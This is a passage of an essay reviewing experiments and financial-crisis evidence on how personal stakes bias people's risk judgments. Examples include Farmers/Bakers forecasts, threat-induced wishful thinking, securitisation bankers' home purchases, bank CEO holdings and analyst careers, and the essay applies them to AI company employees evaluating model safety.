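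Students playing the motorcyclist guessed a higher award than those playing the driver, even though a wrong guess cost them money, which suggests that they believed their guesses. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the gap to selective evaluation of the evidence. Wanting to win cannot be the whole explanation, because it mattered whether students learned their side before or after reading the case, and both groups ended up with the same stake. Like the students who learned their side first, AI staff usually hold their shares before they see a new model's test results.

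The size of the effect is less certain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, and how self-servingly they weighed the legal arguments explained the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares hypotheses in light of the data, favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, though it is better evidence of how the bias arises than of how large it is.

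A bias of this kind can outlast the role that caused it. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, had participants act as prosecutors or defence lawyers and, once they had left that role, asked them to predict the court's ruling. The predictions still favoured their former side, even though participants expected a substantial payment for accuracy. Engel and Glöckner attribute this to coherence effects, in which people adjust how they read each piece of evidence until it all fits together, and then keep that interpretation. If AI staff do the same, an employee who sells all her shares may keep the view of the risk that she formed while she held them.

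*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared the public statements and private judgments of people with a conflict of interest. The private judgments shifted along with the public ones, even when participants had an incentive to be objective. One possible reason is that people more easily recall arguments they have already made. The paper gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client that her firm can help it succeed, and later has to report on whether the client will stay in business. Similarly, a safety researcher who has spent a year telling recruits how careful her company is may find those same arguments persuasive when she reviews its next model.

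### Gaining or losing from a price

People in a lawsuit also want to win the argument, and they may remember their own side's evidence best. Mayraz designed an experiment without either complication. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price, between £4,000 and £16,000. In half of the sessions, the students were "Farmers", who received £1 for every £1,000 by which the later price exceeded £4,000. In the other half, they were "Bakers", who received £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. In the standard sessions, both groups could also earn up to £1 for an accurate forecast. Both groups saw the same charts, and their predictions could not affect the price.

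Farmers forecast prices £452 higher than Bakers did, a gap of nearly 4% of the possible range. If the stakes had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 such experiments. The gap was £635 for the charts that participants found hardest to judge and £269 for the easier ones.

The students' forecasts might not have matched their beliefs, for two reasons. First, a cautious Farmer might deliberately forecast a low price so that she would win the accuracy bonus if her wheat sold badly. This would hide wishful thinking rather than create a false appearance of it. Excluding the thirteen students who admitted to misreporting on purpose raised the gap from £390 to £452. Second, students might have thought the task hopeless and written down whatever number they would like to see. If so, the students least confident in their forecasts should have been the most biased. Instead,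 the gap was £276 among the less confident students and £628 among the more confident ones, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) later tried to repeat the result in *Farmers and Bakers* and found the opposite. They recruited 181 people online and changed several details of the experiment. Bakers forecast prices $427 higher than Farmers did, so each group leaned towards the outcome that would hurt it. Only Farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic. Participants received $8, plus a chance to win $10 for a forecast within $50 of the true price. The paper mentions no payment linked to the price itself, so the profits may have been imaginary. If so, this was a weaker test of a stake than the original, but it is still a reason not to rely on Mayraz's result alone.

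Optimism appeared again among people who trade for a living. Cattle producers in Alabama and Tennessee watched videos of bulls and predicted their sale prices, again for a $10 prize. Ingram, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Seedstock Bull Prices*, found that sellers, but not buyers, expected unrealistically high prices. When producers also saw breeding data, which predict the traits a bull will pass on to its calves, the optimism disappeared in the sample as a whole. This fits Mayraz's finding that the bias was larger when the charts were harder to read.

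### The threat of a loss

Most experiments on wishful thinking have offered people something to gain, and many have found little evidence of it. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) cite one study that found the bias in only one of three tasks, another that found none, and a review of the psychology literature that found it in people's predictions but not in the probabilities they stated. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear is a stronger motive than hope, and they ran five experiments with 1,714 people to test this.

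In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and on others a right tilt did. The shock depended only on the pattern, so participants' answers could not prevent it. Participants identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns correctly and 68.6% of those that could bring a shock. The later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task.

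| Task | Participants | What was at stake | Bonus for a right answer | Change in accuracy when the true pattern was bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one pattern | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | −4 points |
| Tilt of one pattern | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | −17 points |
| Overall tilt of eight patterns | 426 | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | −4 points |
| Commonest colour among 100 dots | 407 | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | −8 points |
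| Tilt of one pattern | 300 | Loss of £0.50 | £1 | −14 points |
| Tilt of one pattern | 300 | Gain of £0.50 | £1 | +5 points |

Across all participants in the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% when the pattern was harmless and 69.8% when it was threatening. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced participants' advantage over guessing by almost a third. The effect was larger for harder patterns in all four experiments.

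Participants in the shock experiment also stated how sure they were, under a rule that gave them the best chance of a prize if they were honest. The computer drew a percentage between 50 and 100. If a participant's stated confidence was at least that high, she won the prize for a correct answer. Otherwise, she won it with a probability equal to the percentage drawn. If she felt 70% sure but said 90%, and the computer drew 80%, she would have a 70% chance of winning instead of the 80% chance an honest answer would have given her. Stated confidence shifted about as much as the answers did, so the threat seems to have changed what people thought they had seen.

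The last two rows of the table describe the fifth experiment, which varied only how the money was described. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a bad pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a good one did. Expected earnings were £8 in both groups, but only the group facing losses was too hopeful. The group facing gains was slightly too gloomy. This may be because some of them hedged, since the gloom was smaller and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving.

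Employees may see their shares as money they could lose or as money they could gain. An employee who has watched her options reach $12 million may feel that a delay would take away money she already has, while a new recruit may see hers as a windfall that might never come. If the laboratory result carries over, the first employee is more likely to talk herself out of bad news. But the possibility of extinction is frightening even to people without shares, and Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that fear alone can make people underestimate danger. A salaried official who reads the same test results therefore also has a motive to underestimate the risk.

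Researchers still disagree about how feelings affect judgment. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, argued that people with a stake in an event mistake their arousal for a sign that the event is likely, which would cause pessimism as well as optimism. De Molière and Harris could not replicate the supporting results in 2016, and the pooled data favoured there being no effect. In a newer theory, pursuing a goal produces feelings that people treat as evidence, so two people with opposite goals can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. This theory has held up better so far. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed the first three experiments behind it, adding back participants who had failed attention checks, and the findings held. They lacked the data to check the fourth and could reproduce the fifth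 only in part. Because they used existing data, their work does not show that a new experiment would give the same result.

### Paying people to be right

Mayraz varied the accuracy bonus to find out which of the two models was correct. When the maximum bonus was £1, the gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298. Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts that a maximum of £5 would reduce the gap to about £60, but the gap in the £5 sessions was £645. The groups were small, so the increase may be due to chance, but the data were inconsistent with the predicted fall.

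Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus by a factor of 20 in their first experiment, 80 in the second and 200 in the third. When the bonus was high, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, so they had noticed the money. They became no more accurate, and their wishful thinking did not detectably decline. In the second experiment, when a right answer could earn £8, participants identified 60% of the patterns that threatened a loss, compared with 71% when they had no money to lose. The difference cost them about 87p each on average, roughly ten minutes' earnings on the website that recruited them.

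The dot task gave a different result, because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count. The roughly 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted, and showed no statistically reliable bias. Another 38% counted sometimes, and among them the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people deceive themselves as far as the evidence allows, rather than weighing the comfort of a false belief against the harm it does, as the optimal-expectations model supposes. On their account, money reduces self-deception only if it leads people to collect better evidence.

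This also explains much of the older work. Bonuses of up to $50 did not reduce football fans' over-optimism about their own team, because effort cannot reveal a match's result in advance. But payment has reduced self-serving errors in memory, where there is a fact to recall.

A bonus for accuracy might therefore help an AI company answer a question such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, because a tester who works harder will get a clearer answer. It is much less promising for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Mayraz suggests using disagreement among informed experts as a sign of how much uncertainty remains, and so how much room there is for wishful thinking. Experts disagree enormously about extinction, which favours removing the stake, for example by paying evaluators in cash, over leaving it in place and adding a reward for accuracy.

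### Loan officers under different pay schemes

Students and online volunteers may be easier to sway than professionals whose job is to judge risk. In an experiment reported in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) had bank loan officers in Gujarat, India, assess real small-business loan applications from a commercial lender's records. Applicants had no credit scores, so the officers had to rely on their own judgment, as AI evaluators often do.

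An earlier draft by Cole and colleagues describes three pay schemes for loan officers. The first rewarded officers for making loans, regardless of how the loans performed. The second rewarded them only for loans that performed well. The third offered larger rewards for good loans and penalized defaults. Under the third scheme, officers put more effort into examining applications and made more profitable decisions.

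Officers on permissive schemes also rated the same loans as significantly less risky than officers on performance pay did, even though many of them had years of experience. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the position of a safety researcher whose bonus depends on a release, but it is weaker evidence about private belief than the wheat experiment. An officer who has approved a loan to earn her commission would look foolish if she then gave it a bad rating, so she might write down a reassuring figure that she does not believe.

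Cole and colleagues also found that two common features of bankers' pay, deferral and a cap on losses, each weakened the effect of the strong incentives on officers. AI staff's pay has both features, since their shares take years to vest and can't fall below zero in value. A company that defers pay to make employees careful may get less caution than it hopes for, because a distant penalty affects them less.

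Officers responded to money in much the same way whether or not they were optimistic, overconfident or averse to risk. Engelmann and colleagues did find that some people were consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others, with a correlation of about 0.5 between one half of the trials and the other. But they measured this over dozens of identical trials, which no employer could do with judgments about catastrophe. Hiring people who appear cautious therefore seems a poor substitute for changing how they are paid.

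### Disclosing the conflict

Knowing that one has a stake is evidently not enough to remove its influence. The students in the lawsuit experiment knew which side they were on, and Mayraz's Farmers knew exactly how much they would gain from a high price, but neither group fully corrected for it. This is a limitation of requiring people to declare their conflicts of interest, as many professions do.

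In a dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure, Cain found that it can also fail to protect the people who receive the advice. The best-known experiment in this line of work, which he ran with Loewenstein and Moore, used a jar of coins. Advisers who could examine the jar closely advised people who saw it only briefly and had to guess its value. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high gave inflated suggestions. When they had to disclose how they were paid, they inflated the suggestions further, perhaps because they felt that the other person had been warned. The guessers made some allowance for this, but too little, and ended up worse off than if they had not been told.

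The advisers in this experiment mostly exaggerated on purpose, so the results concern what people say more than what they believe. Disclosure has another weakness when the adviser is sincere, because readers learn that she has a stake but not how far it has moved her estimate.

Having people write down the weaknesses of their own case has worked better. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) asked participants in the lawsuit experiment to do this before they negotiated, the bias disappeared, along with most of the failures to settle. The researcher could similarly write the best case against a release before estimating its risk. This would take almost no effort, but an employee with $12 million at stake has more reason to do the exercise half-heartedly than students who met for an afternoon.

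### From small sums to large fortunes

Mayraz's students could earn at most £21 in an hour, and Engelmann and colleagues' online participants had no more than £25 to lose at a time. The researcher's shares are worth several hundred thousand times as much, and nobody knows how the bias changes over such a range. When Mayraz halved what participants stood to gain from the price, the gap fell from £495 to £260, but too few people took part for him to rule out chance. When Engelmann and colleagues made the possible loss 50 times as large, participants reported more anxiety but only slightly more wishful thinking, and that increase could also be due to chance. If having a stake matters more than its size, giving safety staff half as many shares would do little to reduce their bias, but if the bias grows in proportion to the stake, theirs is much larger than the bias measured in these experiments.

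Large stakes also give people a reason to investigate. Participants in these studies had between a few seconds and about half an hour to form a view, mostly on their own. A safety team can spend months testing a model and ask outsiders to check its work, which should reduce the influence of hope on its conclusions. But the team works among colleagues who own the same shares, and their agreement may feel like confirmation. Longer exposure could weaken or strengthen the bias. In the electric-shock experiment, the bias was about twice as large in the first half as in the second, which may mean that people got used to the shocks. In the experiment with eight patterns, the bias grew as the trials went on.

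No experiment could include a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay a bonus for accuracy. A Farmer who forecast too high a price lost part of her bonus the same afternoon, whereas a researcher who wrongly dismisses the danger of extinction may feel reassured for years before she finds out she was wrong.

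## What bankers with large stakes believed before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers who dealt in American mortgages had far more at stake than anyone in a laboratory, and they had years to study the evidence. They worked in securitisation, pooling thousands of home loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. The losses ruined several of the firms that had packaged the loans.

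Many people suspect that the bankers saw the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses, like the researcher who believes there is a 5% chance of grave harm and approves the release anyway. They may instead have convinced themselves that a crash was unlikely, like the researcher who has talked herself down to 1%. They would have sold the same securities and given the same assurances either way, so their private spending might be better evidence of what they believed than their conduct at work. A trader who expects house prices to collapse may still sell mortgages for a bonus, but he has little reason to buy a second house with his own money.

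### The bankers' own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used public property records to carry out this test. They drew names at random from the registration list for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, with extra names from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide. They went through 613 names to find 400 people they could use. The largest group they dropped was 94 people who dealt in other kinds of debt, such as credit-card loans. Another 50 had names too common to trace.

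The 400 were mostly vice presidents and managing directors, whose work included pricing and trading the securities. People at this level were closer to the loans than their chief executives were, and they wrote most of the emails, later revealed in lawsuits, that derided mortgage securities as garbage.

Cheng and colleagues compared the securitisation managers with two groups who had no inside knowledge of housing. The first was 400 equity analysts who worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, but covered large companies outside homebuilding. The second was 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The researchers chose lawyers who worked near a securitisation manager's home and were within five years of the manager's age (Cheng, Raina and Xiong 2013, online appendix).

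If someone sold one home and bought another within six months, the researchers counted it as a move, either up to a more expensive home or down to a cheaper one. They counted any other purchase by a homeowner as a second home, and any other sale as a disposal. They divided the number of transactions by the number of people who could have made them, including those who did nothing. They gave little weight to first homes, because people tend to buy those when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they expect prices to do. The table shows the results for 2004 to 2006, the years Cheng and colleagues treat as the bubble.

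| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved up, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second home or moved up, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second home or moved up, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
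| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Bankers who foresaw the crash should have sold their homes early, but the securitisation managers sold slightly less often than the analysts in all three years. They sold a little more often from 2007 to 2009, mainly because those who lost their jobs gave up homes.

The managers bought more homes than either the analysts or the lawyers. Bankers with doubts might have kept the homes they had, because timing a crash is hard and moving is expensive, but stopped buying. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made about seven more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps in 2004 and 2006, and the 2005 gap with the lawyers, were small enough to be due to chance. This is strong evidence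 that the managers were not cautious, but more mixed evidence that they were bolder than other well-paid people.

The gap between managers and analysts was larger where house prices later fell further. In 2004 and 2005, managers in Southern California made about 22 more of these purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts there did. In New York, the difference was between five and six. House prices later fell about twice as far in Los Angeles as in New York. But the Californian comparison covers only 52 people.

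The managers paid interest rates similar to the analysts' and borrowed about the same share of the price, typically 80%. They also did not favour states where a lender cannot easily pursue a borrower's other assets. This is evidence against the possibility that they knew about the bubble but bought anyway because they could pass the risk to someone else.

The managers who bought homes seem to have expected their higher pay to last, rather than wanting to enjoy their bonuses while they could. Their average income rose from $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. Anyone who knew that this increase was temporary should have bought a cheaper house relative to income, but the average price they paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, much as it did among the analysts. Many of them then sold these homes in 2007 and 2008, after owning them only briefly.

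Cheng and colleagues compared each person's returns from trading homes through the end of 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in early 2000. Trading reduced the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and those of the analysts and lawyers by 2.0. After adjustments, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts. The gap between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance.

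### What they knew and what they believed

Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. The issuers' managers should have been best placed to know whether the loans were worse than their credit ratings implied. Yet trading cost them about six points more than it cost the investors' managers. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms that came through best. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders were quietly protecting themselves.

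The managers could still have deceived their customers. They were not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit who took out the riskiest loans, and their homes were not in the pools they sold. A trader could have known that a particular pool of loans was bad, sold it as sound, and sincerely believed that house prices in general would hold up, a distinction Cheng makes in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*. Similarly, an employee of an AI company might knowingly play down one bad test result while honestly believing that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Cheng and colleagues also could not see the managers' other investments, so they could not rule out that some had bet against housing elsewhere, though such bets were difficult and costly to make.

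Showing that pay caused the managers' optimism is even harder. The equity analysts were on bonuses too, so comparing the managers with them does not separate people with a stake from people without one. The gap between issuers and investors could have arisen because people come to believe in what they sell, or because optimists chose to work for issuers. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, Cheng, Raina and Xiong suggest that firms may even have preferred to hire optimists because they cost less to motivate. They also acknowledge that a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble.

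Cole and colleagues' experiment with loan officers partly fills this gap by showing that pay can distort a professional's stated judgment of risk. Pay could plausibly have caused the mortgage bankers' misjudgment too, but neither study shows that it did.

### How denial spreads among colleagues

The managers formed their views among colleagues who could see the same figures on household debt and missed payments. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, describes how a group like this can come to ignore bad news together, even if nobody is deferring to a better-informed colleague or afraid of the boss.

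In his model, the members of a group share a project and all receive the same news about it. Each person either accepts the news or explains it away. Those who still believe in the project press ahead, and the others hold back. The results come later, and each person's share depends partly on what everyone else did. Until then, people enjoy the prospect of a gain and dread the prospect of a loss.

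Suppose that the news is bad. Someone who accepts it can avoid adding to the damage, but she also has to live with knowing what her colleagues' mistakes are about to cost her. Someone who denies it can look forward to success. In a simplified version of the model, she is better off in denial if

a × (G + kd) > K

where G is what she would receive if the project were sound, k is the number of colleagues in denial, and d is the loss that each of them will cause her. K is what her own mistake will cost her if she presses ahead. The weight a measures how much each dollar of hope or dread matters to her while she waits.

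Each member of a hypothetical team of eleven would make $1.1 million from a sound project. If the project is unsound, each person who presses ahead costs every member of the team $100,000 and also wastes $20,000 worth of her own effort, so her mistake costs her $120,000, which is K. Suppose also that a is 0.08. If all ten of her colleagues accept the bad news, denial is worth $88,000 to her in peace of mind, which is less than K, so she accepts the news too. If all ten are in denial, accepting the news means dreading a loss of $1 million. Denial is then worth $168,000 to her, so she joins them. Denial is worth more than K whenever more than four of her colleagues are in denial. The same people, with the same pay and the same news, can therefore end up either all accepting the news or all in denial.

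Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It applies only when other people's denial does harm. If misplaced confidence makes a sports team play better, bad news about the opposition matters less, so each player finds that news easier to accept.

The groups most at risk of denial, according to Bénabou, work on new and complex technologies that usually make money but have a small chance of disaster. Their members also find it hard to leave, because their savings, skills or reputations depend on the project. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its shares on its last day. Denial also tends to spread from managers to workers, who have more reason to adopt their manager's view because his mistakes can put them out of work, while theirs seldom hurt him as much. Once everyone has committed to the project, they will not want to hear dissent, so Bénabou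 thinks groups do better to protect it in advance. Even regulators may prefer to believe in a soft landing once a crash would be large enough to ruin their reputations.

An AI company has most of these features. An employee who sells her shares has less to fear from a fall in the price, but selling them does not protect her from extinction. For that kind of danger, k includes people at rival companies, and their mistakes threaten a salaried safety researcher as much as a shareholder. If a rival would proceed anyway, she already has a reason to hurry, and in Bénabou's model she also finds the risk harder to see.

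The evidence for the model is indirect. Bénabou cites the home purchases as consistent with it, but notes that nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market. The contagion depends on larger losses producing more denial, and Bénabou assumes that people deny less when mistakes harm them more. Engelmann and colleagues' experiments gave little support to either idea.

### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

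If denial spreads from leaders to their staff, the leaders' beliefs matter most. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined the chief executives of 95 American banks at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had the largest stake, at just over $1 billion, followed by Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers with $911 million.

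Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse in the crisis when their chiefs had more exposure to the share price, the opposite of what we would expect if owning shares made people careful. They measured exposure by how many dollars a chief would gain from a 1% rise in the share price, which was about half a million for the median chief. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a group varies, was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The result held when they left out investment banks such as Lehman. After allowing for other differences between the banks, they found no reliable connection between returns and large cash bonuses or stock options, which many commentators had blamed.

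The study is better evidence that large stakes failed to make bankers careful than that they made bankers reckless. A bank that grew quickly by taking risks would have had a high share price in 2006, so its chief's stake would have been valuable even if it had no effect on him. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for each bank's size and recent share performance, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The percentage of the bank that a chief owned, which does not rise with the share price, had no statistically reliable connection with returns.

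The bank CEOs did not sell their shares in time either. In most quarters of 2007 and 2008, they sold only around 2% of their shares, and more than three-quarters of them reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for hedges against a fall in the share price and found none. The CEOs lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was only about $5 million. Like the managers who bought second homes, they apparently did not expect a crash. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the CEOs took risks they thought would benefit shareholders, and that the crisis cannot be blamed on poor alignment between the interests of CEOs and shareholders.

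### What executives had already sold

Cayne and Fuld each lost more than $900 million from the peak value of their remaining shares. Commentators often cited such losses as proof that pay could not have encouraged the risks. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) added up what the top five executives at each firm had received from 2000 until the collapse. The table gives its estimates in 2009 dollars.

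| Top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total cash received | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

The executives therefore took out hundreds of millions of dollars more than their holdings had been worth in 2000, while investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. Each team had sold more shares before the collapse than it held when it happened. The firms did not claw back any of the bonuses, even though the profits they were based on had disappeared.

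The facts in Bebchuk and colleagues' study are compatible with those in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's, although Bhagat and Bolton (2011) present the two as opposing views of the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted what executives lost after 2006, and Bebchuk and colleagues counted what they had gained since 2000. Bebchuk and colleagues also accept, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz do, that executives who kept so many shares cannot have anticipated the collapse of 2008.

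They disagree about what follows for incentives, and Bebchuk and colleagues have the better argument. Suppose a strategy doubles the value of an executive's shares but has a 10% chance each year of destroying the firm. If she sells a fifth of her shares at the end of each of the next five years, as long as the firm survives, she will collect on average about 47% more than she would with a safe strategy that left the share price unchanged. In any one year she expects the firm to survive, so a collapse would surprise her and wipe out the shares she had not yet sold, but her pay would still have rewarded the gamble.

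Fahlenbrach and Stulz also asked whether the chief executives' interests matched those of shareholders, not whether they matched everyone else's. Because shareholders have limited liability, a chief executive who serves them faithfully may take risks whose worst losses fall on other people. They cite research suggesting that tying bankers' pay more closely to share prices could make the financial system less stable.

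*The Wages of Failure* covers only two firms, both of which collapsed, and does not compare them with banks whose executives sold less. It shows that the executives had a reason to gamble, but cannot show that they acted on it. Bebchuk and colleagues say that the executives may simply have failed to recognise the risks.

### From houses to AI

Mortgage bankers before 2008 understood their products and stood to lose their fortunes if those products failed. This did not make the average securitisation manager cautious with his own home, and the bank chiefs with the most to lose did not run safer banks. Their record is evidence against the argument, sometimes made, that AI staff would surely notice a serious danger because they understand the technology and would lose their fortunes if it went wrong. The comparison is closest for a survivable disaster, such as a cyberattack that bankrupts an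 AI company. The company's founders could lose most of their wealth and still be rich from earlier share sales, as Cayne's and Fuld's teams were.

The comparison is weaker for extinction. A banker who foresaw the crash could sell his house in 2006, rent for a few years and buy a similar one for perhaps 30% less. An AI researcher who foresees extinction has no such trade, so her personal finances are much weaker evidence of what she believes.

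The bankers could also measure much of their risk. Bénabou cites research by Foote, Gerardi and Willen, who found that analysts at the banks understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell. Their mistake was to treat a fall as very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop across the country. An AI safety team has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate the odds of extinction or identify the warning signs. In the experiments, wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was harder to interpret, so AI staff may be more prone to it than the bankers were.

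House prices had fallen before in particular places and periods, and some prominent people loudly warned that they would fall again. But many traders apparently believed that prices could not fall everywhere at once. Past busts did not prevent this error, but they gave sceptics precedents to cite, which people who warn of human extinction from AI do not have.

AI companies may be better placed than banks in one respect, because some of them openly say that their products could cause a catastrophe, so raising the subject there is not taboo. But an employee can acknowledge a danger in general and still underestimate it when judging a particular release. Cheng and colleagues warn that making bankers hold more restricted shares may not prevent another crisis if the bankers sincerely misjudge the risk. An AI company that relied on long vesting periods to keep its staff careful would have the same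 problem, because staff would have to see the danger before their shares could give them a reason to avoid it.

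## Forecasts by analysts, credit raters and fund managers

Mortgage bankers had to judge where house prices were going, but their job was to sell securities. Stock analysts forecast company profits, credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower won't repay, and private equity managers report what the unsold companies in their funds are worth. Because estimating is part of their job, their work is closer to that of a risk evaluator, who judges whether an AI system is safe to build or release. Like the bankers, they often gain from good news. They publish thousands of estimates, and the outcomes usually become known within a few years, so researchers can measure how biased the estimates are.

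### Stock analysts and their next jobs

Fund managers want accurate forecasts from brokerage analysts, but the analysts' employers benefit from optimistic ones, which help bring in trading commissions and fees from companies that hire the brokerage's bankers to sell their shares. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested whether accuracy or optimism mattered more for an analyst's career. They followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 American brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They could not see individual pay, so they tracked moves between the ten most prestigious houses, where a star could earn more than $15 million a year, and all the others. In a typical year, 2.7% of experienced analysts at the less prestigious houses moved up, and 7.8% of those at the top houses moved down.

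Hong and Kubik measured accuracy by ranking analysts who covered the same company by the size of their forecast errors, so that analysts weren't penalized for following companies whose profits were hard to predict. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. They calculated both scores over three years. To isolate the reward for optimism, they compared analysts with similar accuracy, controlling for experience, employer, year, and the number of companies each analyst followed.

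| Analysts | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | 32% lower, but could be chance |
| Most optimistic tenth, at similar accuracy | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Most pessimistic tenth, at similar accuracy | 6% lower, but could be chance | 10% higher, but could be chance |

Accuracy was rewarded, contrary to what many critics of Wall Street believed. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic had about a 5% chance each year of moving up to a top brokerage, compared with less than 3% for the rest. Pessimists missed out on this advantage but suffered no other clear penalty.

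Accuracy mattered less when the employer had more to gain from good news. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's chance of moving down by about six percentage points if she covered no companies that her firm had recently helped to go public. If such companies made up 5% of her list, the increase was about four points, and extreme optimism protected her more. The penalty for inaccuracy also shrank during the stock market boom, from 8.1 points in 1986–1995 to 4.6 in 1996–2000. It was 1.6 points for analysts whom fund managers had voted the best in their industry, compared with 5.2 for everyone else. Some of these differences are only weakly significant, but they are all in the same direction.

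These results show what employers rewarded, but they don't prove that any analyst shaded a forecast to get the reward. Hong and Kubik cite press accounts that Merrill Lynch parted with Jonathan Cohen, who would not go along with internet companies' own projections, and hired Henry Blodget, who was willing to. If Blodget believed the projections, Merrill's forecasts could have become more optimistic without anyone changing their mind. Hong and Kubik also point out that an optimistic report needs convincing evidence, so the top brokerage houses may have been hiring people for their skill at making a case.

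Another possible motive is access. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts bias their forecasts to stay on good terms with a company's managers, who then share more information with them. The pattern was the same whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business. Access cannot fully explain Hong and Kubik's result, since they compared analysts of similar accuracy. But it also matters in AI, where an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model and may worry that a harsh report will make permission harder to get next time.

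Career capital could influence AI evaluators more than it did these analysts. Companies announce their profits every year, so an analyst who is always too hopeful builds a visible record of errors. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, so an AI evaluator has less reason not to please employers. Hong and Kubik's findings suggest that career rewards will affect AI forecasts, but the direction depends on whether the evaluator hopes to work next for an AI company or a safety organisation.

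### Who pays for a credit rating

Before 2008, banks bundled mortgage securities and other debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each CDO into layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first and bore losses last, so it could earn the highest credit rating, AAA. Investors accept lower interest on AAA debt, so a larger AAA tranche is more profitable for the issuing bank, which also chooses and pays the rating agency.

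Suppose the agency's computer model implies that $700 million of a $1 billion CDO is safe enough for an AAA rating. The CDO can then lose $300 million before holders of the top tranche lose anything. If the agency's staff raise the figure to $780 million, the cushion shrinks to $220 million, but buyers still see an AAA rating.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency frequently made upward adjustments of this kind, which grew over time. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

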